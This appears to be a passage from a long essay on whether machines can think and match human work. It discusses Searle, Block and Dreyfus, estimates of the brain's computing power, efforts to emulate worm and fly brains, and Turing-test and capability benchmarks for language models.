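Searle doesn't think that a mind needs anything beyond physical processes. He believes that brains cause minds, and SIUE's *Searle* stresses that he doesn't regard the mind as a separate substance. He also rejected the label "materialist" because he thought that materialists left out conscious experience. He answers yes to the question of whether a machine could think: "We are precisely such machines." He holds that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could also think, and that perhaps something with a quite different chemistry could too. He compares the question of a different chemistry to asking whether anything other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only investigation can settle.

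Searle denies that a programme alone is enough to produce understanding. The same programme can run on silicon or on water pipes with valves, and he argues that the pipes would reproduce the pattern of a brain's activity but not its causal powers, meaning its ability to produce understanding. On his view, a device with those powers would think because of its physical make-up, whatever programme it ran.

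Searle (2002) accepts in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a computer can simulate a brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But he thinks a simulated brain needn't understand anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The comparison works for storms, because rain consists of water, but not for calculation. A computer that simulates an accountant adding a column of figures gets the total, and it's hard to see what more adding could require. A simulated game of chess is likewise a game of chess. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, weak AI treats even a computer's calculation as "as-if" calculation, but the client who asked for the total still gets it.

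Searle's deeper objection is that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0; people assign these meanings. On a loose enough definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its molecules' movements matches the programme's structure. He grants that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but thinks computation would still depend on an observer.

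This seems to confuse what causes a computer's behavior with what its symbols mean. If you press a different key, a real computer will predictably do something different, and the wall won't. That would be true even if nobody were there to interpret the result. What the symbols mean, and whether they mean anything to the machine, is a separate question.

People who buy translations and tax returns interpret the meaning themselves, so a computer that simulates such cognitive work well enough has done the work. Simulating a plumber does not mend pipes, but a computer that controls real tools might, and the result would then depend on the tools as well as the programme.

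Understanding consists partly of abilities, such as drawing the right conclusion from a story or noticing a mistake in an argument, and a machine that successfully imitates these abilities has them. The experience of understanding something may be more like wetness, which a simulation of water lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which running a programme can create understanding without consciousness.

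### Block's stored conversations

Turing's test assumes that good answers are a sign of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that gives good answers without any intelligence. A huge team of programmers first writes down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. They might write that side as Block's Aunt Bertha would have spoken, to give the machine a consistent character.

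The machine then only has to search the stored conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It always has a sensible reply, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

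Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he doesn't require machines to think the way people do. He imagines Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also thinks that a machine that had learned to solve problems would be showing its own intelligence, not just that of its makers.

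Nobody could build the stored-conversation machine, because it would have to store far more conversations than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Block uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are 10¹⁵ to the hundredth power, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations to store. Storing just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say would cut this to about 10⁷⁵⁰.

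Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which one possible counterexample is enough to refute. The computer pioneers John McCarthy and Claude Shannon had already raised a similar worry in the 1950s. Gonçalves reports that Stuart Shieber later examined this worry in depth and judged it invalid.

The size of the table matters a great deal when we ask what a real machine's behaviour is evidence of. A machine that gives sensible answers to a wide range of questions its makers never foresaw can't be looking the answers up, so it must be working them out from something much smaller than such a table. A short or predictable test doesn't show this. Joseph Weizenbaum's programme of the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions, and Block mentions that Weizenbaum's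 secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A test of what a machine can do therefore needs material that the machine can't have stored.

Work often involves new information. A financial adviser who could not discuss the latest events would soon lose her clients, and Block concedes that his machine could not discuss them unless its programmers kept adding to it.

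Block also considers a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and so behaves exactly as he would. Block thinks it is only calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy. This example is less convincing than the stored table, because the calculation has a state corresponding to everything that happens in the philosopher's brain and the table doesn't. And if the arguments the computer types are good, a journal could publish them either way.

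### Biological naturalism

Searle called his view biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a newer version in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2025). He distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, from consciousness, which concerns whether it has any experience at all. People expect the two to go together because they do in humans. Seth can therefore accept that computers will become very capable and still doubt that they will feel anything.

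One of his reasons is that brains don't divide neatly into hardware and software. You can move a program from one computer to another without changing the hardware of either. In a brain, activity keeps changing the cells that produce it, so there may be no separate program to move.

His other main reason concerns staying alive. A brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, including its temperature and blood pressure, and Seth suggests that our most basic feelings are our experience of this regulation. He traces the connection to metabolism, through which living cells keep rebuilding themselves. A computer does not depend on its calculations to keep itself in existence. Seth presents the view as plausible but unproven.

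In *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make a related argument. They accept that brains compute, but argue that biological computation differs from digital computation. It combines discrete events, such as the firing of a nerve cell, with continuous changes. Processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, affect one another so closely that nobody can isolate one level as "the algorithm". Energy limits also shape the computation. If consciousness depends on these features, a better program won't produce it, although a different kind of hardware might.

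The difficulty for all such views is that every creature we are confident is conscious is both alive and equipped with a nervous system organised in a certain way, so the evidence doesn't show which of these matters for consciousness.

Functionalists say that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. They define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Chalmers has defended a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, so you go on saying that the sky looks blue. If the chips can't support consciousness, then either your experience fades while you sincerely describe it as vivid, or it vanishes all at once when the surgeons replace a particular neuron. Chalmers finds both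 very implausible and concludes that the experience would remain.

Seth objects that there may be no such chip. Neurons also take in nutrients and get rid of waste, and these activities affect when they fire, so a perfect replacement might have to be another living cell. This is a fair objection to using the thought experiment as a proof, but it doesn't show that the details a chip would leave out matter for consciousness. Functionalists can reply that an imperfect chip might preserve everything that matters.

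None of this implies that computers will do any particular job badly, unless the continuous chemistry of the brain contributes something to people's work that a digital computer couldn't approximate. Jefferson pointed out in 1949 that nerve impulses are chemical as well as electrical. Around June 1951, in a letter that Gonçalves quotes, Turing told the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley that if what we know about neurons fits a statistical description, a large enough computer can calculate samples of what they would do. He expected the result to be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than a man.

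In *The brain is not a computer*, the philosopher Dorothea Olkowski bases a biological objection on emotion. She draws on the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, who trace basic feelings such as fear, rage and care to the brainstem rather than the cortex, which handles reasoning and language. If they are right, a machine could have something like the abilities of the cortex without any feelings, and so could do most paid work without being conscious. Olkowski also argues that the brain's signals are too chemically complex for the yes-or-no logic of computers. This argument is weaker, because strings of yes-or-no digits can represent a chemical concentration as precisely as anyone can measure it.

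### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

Unlike Searle and Seth, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that computers would fail at the work. He was criticizing the approach that dominated AI from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which computers manipulated symbols according to rules. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that this was necessary and sufficient for intelligent action. As a post on the blog iCog explains, Dreyfus thought that human intelligence lies instead in skills people use without effort in everyday situations, and that nobody could turn these skills into a list of facts.

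Dreyfus and his brother Stuart used the example of learning to drive. A beginner changes gear at a certain speed because the instructor told her to. An experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and usually can't state a rule that covers what she does. On their account, she has stopped needing the rules rather than learned to apply them faster.

Dreyfus also thought that a programme following rules would struggle to pick out the relevant facts. Suppose a programme that runs a hotel reception stores a million facts, and a guest complains about a smell of gas. The programme has to work out which facts matter, and checking them all would take too long. A rule for choosing among them would have to depend on the situation, so the programme would need another rule to identify the situation, and so on. A human receptionist just sees that she has to get people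 out of the building. According to iCog, the philosopher Mike Wheeler remarked that nobody had ever solved this difficulty, which is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem.

In 1965 Dreyfus scorned how poorly chess programmes played, and two years later one called MacHack beat him. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Gonçalves recounts that McCarthy was disappointed in the victory because this level of play took many millions of times as much computing as a human player needs. So even if Dreyfus was right about how experts play, we could not infer from his account whether a machine could beat them by other means.

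Dreyfus was right that writing down what everybody knows would not give machines common sense, but wrong about what machines could do. Such attempts never produced a programme that could cope with ordinary conversation. But language models now answer questions like Schank's about stories on almost any subject, without having been given a description of restaurants. They learned from examples, which is closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than to Newell and Simon's. They also don't consult rules to decide what is relevant. Training adjusts how strongly each part of a text influences how the model processes every other part. This often works, though it is less reliable on long projects in which many files must be consistent with each other.

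In the 1980s Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus also argued that a neural network would generalise from its own experience as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours, with similar abilities and even similar injuries. Language models count against this, since they have no bodies but generalise in recognisably human ways. However, they learned from what people with bodies wrote, and from trainers who told them which answers were appropriate, so this ability may still depend on people having bodies, even if the machine doesn't need one. People blind from birth similarly learn a surprising amount about colour by talking to people who can see.

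Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch later argued in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that thinking grows out of perceiving and acting. Around the same time, the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and see than to get from there to language. He concluded that engineers should start with simple robots in the real world, and predicted that reasoning would be fairly easy to add once those worked.

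Brooks was right that moving and perceiving are hard, since robots are still clumsy at much manual work. But computers were writing usable legal summaries before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, so engineers didn't have to solve those problems first.

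## What measurements of the brain show about building its equal

Turing had to guess how much a brain stores and how fast it works. Neuroscientists can now count the brain's cells, record some of their activity and trace some of their connections. These measurements suggest that computers are already fast enough to do what a brain does, unless single nerve cells do far more than most models assume. The measurements also show that nobody is close to copying a human brain or even a worm's.

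### How much arithmetic a brain is worth

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals through branches called dendrites. When enough signals arrive, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down its output fibre to junctions called synapses. There the spike makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and learning changes their strengths.

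Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used this picture to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's cognitive tasks. An operation here is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. He took for granted that a sufficiently powerful computer could do these tasks, so his estimate is not evidence that one could. His main calculation goes like this:

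1. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all.
2. An average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second.
3. Modelling the arrival of one spike takes between 1 and 100 operations. One is enough if the spike simply adds the synapse's strength to a running total. A hundred leaves room for complications, such as the way the effect of a spike rises and fades.
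4. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The brain uses too little energy for its neurons to average about 100 spikes a second, the rate earlier writers often assumed, though some neurons can fire that fast. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on this.

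In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ operations per second. The B200, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2024, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ at the precision often used for training. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a single B200 does arithmetic fast enough to match a brain. If the top of his range is right, matching a brain would take about 50 B200s.

Storage is a bigger problem. Carlsmith guesses that one byte (eight binary digits) would be precise enough for this arithmetic. If each synapse's strength takes one byte, 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 terabytes, which is near the top of the range that Turing quoted for the brain, though he favoured the bottom. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so storing the strengths alone would take more than 500 of them, and they would have to exchange data very quickly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues,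 2025) also identifies memory and the connections between chips, not processing speed, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

### How complicated a single neuron is

Within Carlsmith's ranges, the number of synapses and the firing rate can each change the result by a factor of 10, and the number of operations per spike by a factor of 100. A different choice matters far more. The calculation above covers what happens when spikes arrive, but a computer also has to work out whether each neuron fires in response. Carlsmith compares the cost of doing this with different models of a neuron:

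| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated 100 times a second | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two short equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of one neuron | 10²¹ |
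| The detailed model itself | perhaps 10²⁴ |

David Beniaguev and colleagues described the deep network in a 2019 preprint, which was published in a journal in 2021. They started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They gave it random inputs and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. Doing this well took a network seven layers deep. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. Signals that pass through these receptors can strengthen one another, so their combined effect can be greater than their sum.

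Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second to imitate one neuron. For a whole brain, that comes to 2 × 10²¹, two million times his central estimate. About a million B200s could do this much arithmetic, drawing about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a model of a human neuron less accurately than a model of a rat neuron. The paper attributes this to the human cell's larger and more complex dendrites and to stronger NMDA effects.

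These results make the low estimates less certain, but they don't refute them. Beniaguev and his colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. They also required very precise predictions, and the brain may not depend on the exact timing of most spikes. The difficulty of predicting something is also a poor measure of how much useful computation it does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can.

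Dendrites could also make a neuron more versatile without adding much arithmetic. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes about 1,000 operations, and deciding whether the total is enough to fire takes perhaps another 10. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, and each branch processes its own subtotal before passing it on, the number of operations rises only from 1,010 to 1,120. This argument is weaker if a computer has to update every branch every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives.

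Beniaguev and colleagues suggested training a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, an experiment that could help settle the matter. If one cell could do that, the high estimates would be much more believable. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it could.

For some neurons, simple models already work well. In 2001 Justin Keat and colleagues modelled cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits responding to a flickering light. When the researchers repeated the same flicker, the model's spikes matched a cell's responses about as closely as those responses matched one another. Turing's argument requires this kind of match. But the retina is unusually easy to study, and nobody knows how well such models would work deep in the cortex, where researchers often can't say what task a neuron is doing.

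Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Any device that erases information must use a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits per second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. If they are right, the 10²⁴ operations in the last row of the table are mostly needed to describe a neuron's physics, not to do what the neuron does.

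### Twenty watts

The comparison between the brain's 20 watts and the B200's 1,000 or so is a comparison of power, the rate at which each uses energy. It doesn't show which is more efficient, because that depends on how much computation the brain does:

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per joule, brain | Operations per joule, B200 | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ per second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² | Chip, 4 times |
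| 10¹⁵ per second | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹² | Brain, 25 times |
| 10¹⁷ per second | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² | Brain, 2,500 times |

Anyone who says the brain is thousands of times more efficient than a chip is assuming that the brain does a great deal of computation.

For paid work, the energy needed to finish a job is more relevant. A brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour, as much as one B200 uses in 72 seconds. If an AI system can do an hour's work with less than 72 seconds of one chip's time, it uses less energy than the worker's brain. This comparison leaves out the energy for cooling the chip and for the rest of the worker's body, which uses several times as much as the brain.

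Training a large model can take far more energy than a brain uses while growing up. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. If a company trains a model on 10,000 B200 chips for three months, the chips use about 22,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what 6,000 brains use in twenty years. But the company can then run many copies of the model, whereas each person has to grow up separately. A high energy bill might make AI too expensive for some work, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't do it.

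### Why enough computing power does not supply the programme

Carlsmith points out that a computer as fast as a brain would still need software, and says that the right software may be very hard to create.

Training is one way to turn computing power into software, but training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times as many.

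On his central estimate, a brain does the equivalent of about 6 × 10²³ operations in twenty years. The three-month training run described above could involve about 1.6 × 10²⁶, about 250 times as many, and leading AI companies have clusters large enough for such a run. But none of the six models that Hong tried in 2026 met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If the central estimate is roughly right, having done less arithmetic than a person doesn't explain why AI systems fall short. They may need better data or a better way of learning, or evolution may have given people a head start that training has to make up for.

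Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found in 2017 that even complete access to a brain may not be enough to reveal how its programme works. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple computer chip from the 1970s. They could observe and change anything in it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns but didn't explain how the chip processed information. Engineers understand the 6502 because people designed it, but nobody has such a design for the brain.

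### Copying a worm and a fly

Chalmers's emulation argument relies on copying a brain because this would not require understanding the brain's programme. Researchers would record a living animal's brain activity, then slice and image the brain to trace its wiring, and finally build a computer model that fits both sets of data.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might copy the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

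The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. In 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the wiring diagram, with a simulated body, now reproduce specific behaviours. These models still don't reproduce everything the worm does. A lack of computing power can't explain this gap, because even with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating 302 neurons takes fewer than 10⁹ operations per second, which is within a phone's capacity.

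Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, it has only four ingredients:

- which neurons connect to which;
- how strong each connection is, judged by its number of synapses;
- whether each neuron excites or inhibits others;
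- a very simple rule for when a neuron fires.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. Cuarto Poder puts the model's overall accuracy at 91%, whereas Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts it at 95%. The study was about feeding and grooming, so neither figure describes how well the model predicts everything a fly does. The model is simple, yet it predicts some real behaviour, which suggests that much of what these circuits do depends on their wiring.

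Eon Systems then connected this model to a simulated body. Its video shows the simulated fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. The company calls this the first embodied emulation of a whole brain to produce several behaviours. But the brain scan didn't include the neurons that drive the muscles, so Eon linked the brain's signals to movement patterns already built into the body model. The video therefore doesn't show how much of the movement comes from the copied brain. The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories, because its synapses never change. When The Decoder covered the project in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of the work, so outsiders couldn't check it.

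A larger wiring diagram became available in 2026. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how Google and the Janelia Research Campus spent a decade mapping the central nervous system of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections. They cut the tissue into very thin slices, photographed the slices with electron microscopes, used AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and had people check the results. Within days of the map's release, hobbyists had connected it to video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Leong thinks these demonstrations show that a mapped brain can take in arbitrary sensory data and make useful decisions.

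The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault disagrees. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't have a working loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's author admitted that the system had been trained heavily on one song and couldn't play others. It hardly used its visual input. A simple check would be to scramble the fly's wiring and train the system again. If it played just as well, we would learn nothing about the fly from its performance.

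### From flies to mammals

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then sliced the same tissue and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, although they had fully checked only some of the neurons. The map is valuable because it combines wiring and activity from the same animal, which Zanichelli and colleagues say is exceptionally rare. But it covers only about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain.

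Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain about $10 trillion. With present methods the cost would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

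Researchers have also simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but in a very simplified form. Such a simulation shows that the hardware can handle that many simplified neurons. It is not a copy of someone's brain, because it lacks data on how a real brain's neurons connect and behave.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can affect which others, but not how strongly, how quickly or in what circumstances. Electron microscopes reveal the shapes of cells but very little about the molecules in them. Researchers can count the synapses between two neurons, but they usually can't identify each synapse's receptors or its ion channels, the tiny gates that help determine when a neuron fires.

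The diagram also doesn't show neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave and can alter a circuit's output while its wiring stays the same. Glia, the brain's other cells, may matter too. In zebrafish, some glia keep track of failed actions and cause the animal to change its behaviour. A map made from a dead brain records its connections at one moment, but an emulation also needs the rules by which those connections change as the brain learns.

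Recording activity could fill some of these gaps, but no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Several different models may fit even good recordings. To choose between the models, researchers must stimulate particular neurons and see what happens. Some now propose doing this systematically in the worm.

An emulation may not need all this information exactly. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces a steady rhythm that controls the stomach muscles. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified model of this circuit and found that very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties gave similar rhythms. So a model could get many details wrong and still produce the right rhythm. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details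 also help it switch smoothly between modes, which most models can't reproduce. A model that copies one behaviour well may therefore fail when conditions change.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody will ever have an adequate model of a brain. The worm is good evidence for this claim so far, because researchers have had its complete wiring diagram for nearly forty years and still have not made a faithful copy. The fly model is evidence against the claim, because it makes correct predictions despite leaving out almost everything about the molecules in a fly's brain. Neither case settles how much detail a human emulation would need.

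### Machines that are not copies of brains

Developers train today's AI systems rather than copying them from a brain. The idea of artificial neurons that add up weighted inputs came from the brain, but the weights come from training. The difficulty of emulating a brain is therefore not evidence that a trained system can't match people at work.

Carlsmith compares his estimate to studying an old steel bridge to learn how many bricks a new one would need. You might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that you need that many, because a better design could use fewer. Similarly, an AI system could do a job with much less computation than a brain uses, particularly if the job uses only a few of the brain's abilities.

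Measurements of the brain give some support to Turing's premises about calculation, storage and speed. Simple models predict the behaviour of some real neurons and circuits well, and existing hardware can meet most estimates of the computing power required. The support for calculation is limited, because no one has reproduced an entire nervous system. Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate a human brain within centuries is plausible but far from established. Engineers are finding their programmes by training systems, and only tests of what those systems can do will show how good the programmes are.

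## Tests of machines and people on the same mental abilities

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran Turing's imitation game with modern language models, and the judges often mistook the model for the human. A model can win with less ability than one might expect, so other researchers test reasoning, memory and mathematics separately.

### The imitation game with language models

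*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. Each judge typed to two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other a program. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students in one experiment and 158 people from an online research panel in the other. A judge who can't tell the witnesses apart would choose the program about half the time.

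Before each game the researchers gave the model written instructions, called a prompt. One prompt said only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other, the persona prompt, told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a later experiment, 205 new players had fifteen minutes instead of five. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the program as the human:

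| Program | Persona, 5 minutes | No persona, 5 minutes | Persona, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |

Judges chose ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, in 23% of the shorter games and 17% of the longer ones.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than the real person, whom they chose in only 27% of its games. They mostly made small talk, and they took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs that they were talking to a person. Turing had expected machines to fake such weaknesses, but here the researchers had worked out what would convince a judge, and the models did much worse without that help. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

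Turing predicted that a machine would fool 30% of judges. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was not his standard for winning the game, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. GPT-4.5 fulfils the prediction even without the persona, since judges then identified it correctly in only 64% of games. However, it needs the persona to do as well as a person.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the game. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge talk to a single witness. Despite the paper's title, judges thought real people were human more often (67% of the time) than they thought GPT-4 was (54%).

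*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish. In 36 games, judges trying to spot the machine were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is too few games to rule out a moderate ability to spot it.

Machines did much worse when they had to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best English-speaking system for a human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for human speakers. The systems included older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

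Passing the Turing test shows that a model can hold a fairly short typed conversation with a stranger. This matters for customer service and fraud, but it is weak evidence about most jobs, because the judges rarely gave the witnesses a difficult problem to solve.

### Ten abilities, scored one by one

Hendrycks and colleagues measure AGI by scoring a machine out of 10 on each mental ability, with no points for seeming human. They divide the 10 points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding the rule behind a set of examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adapting. In one question about beliefs, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the machine must say whether she is likely to know. To test adapting, one task has the machine sort cards by an unstated rule,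 with only simple feedback on each attempt.

They describe kinds of task instead of fixing a list of questions, which makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on the answers. The disadvantage is that two graders may give the same model different scores. Their own scores were:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
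| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Most of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics, and the ability to process images and sound. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In a typical question, the model must name the main conflict in a film the user showed it last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide such a gap, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

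These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, took its figures from their table. Today's models would almost certainly score higher on reasoning, but we would need a new assessment to know their total.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the deeper problem that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of twenty digits is a much greater feat of memory for a person than for a language model that has the digits in the text it is processing.

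*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving AI systems and a sample of people the same tests of ten mental faculties. A system might beat the median person on some faculties, beat the median person on all of them, or beat the best person in the sample on all of them. This would make the human standard less vague than "a well-educated adult", though even a good sample won't cover everything people can do.

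### Learning an unfamiliar game

Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles as tests of on-the-spot reasoning. In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the player enters a small game-like environment without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that people can solve every environment.

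The best models scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. François Chollet, who presented the test, said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The two set-ups used different harnesses, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and each of the model's moves back to the game. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the standard harness is neutral between companies, while the other preserves OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. With the second harness, Astra could therefore build on the reasoning behind its earlier moves.

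The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher figure is arguably better for comparing it with people, because they can remember their reasoning between moves, but it measures Astra working with software that Astra's maker designed. The 37-point gap suggests that Astra's success depends heavily on that software.

The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, because a player that tries everything may eventually finish without learning much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve the levels it completed. This is good evidence that the model can learn something new rather than just repeat what it has read, but weaker evidence that it could learn a job this way. The environments are small and designed to be solvable, and they respond immediately, whereas a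 new manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right.

### Mathematics and originality

Mathematics is a good place to test Lovelace's objection that machines can't originate anything, because people can check a proof without knowing what produced it.

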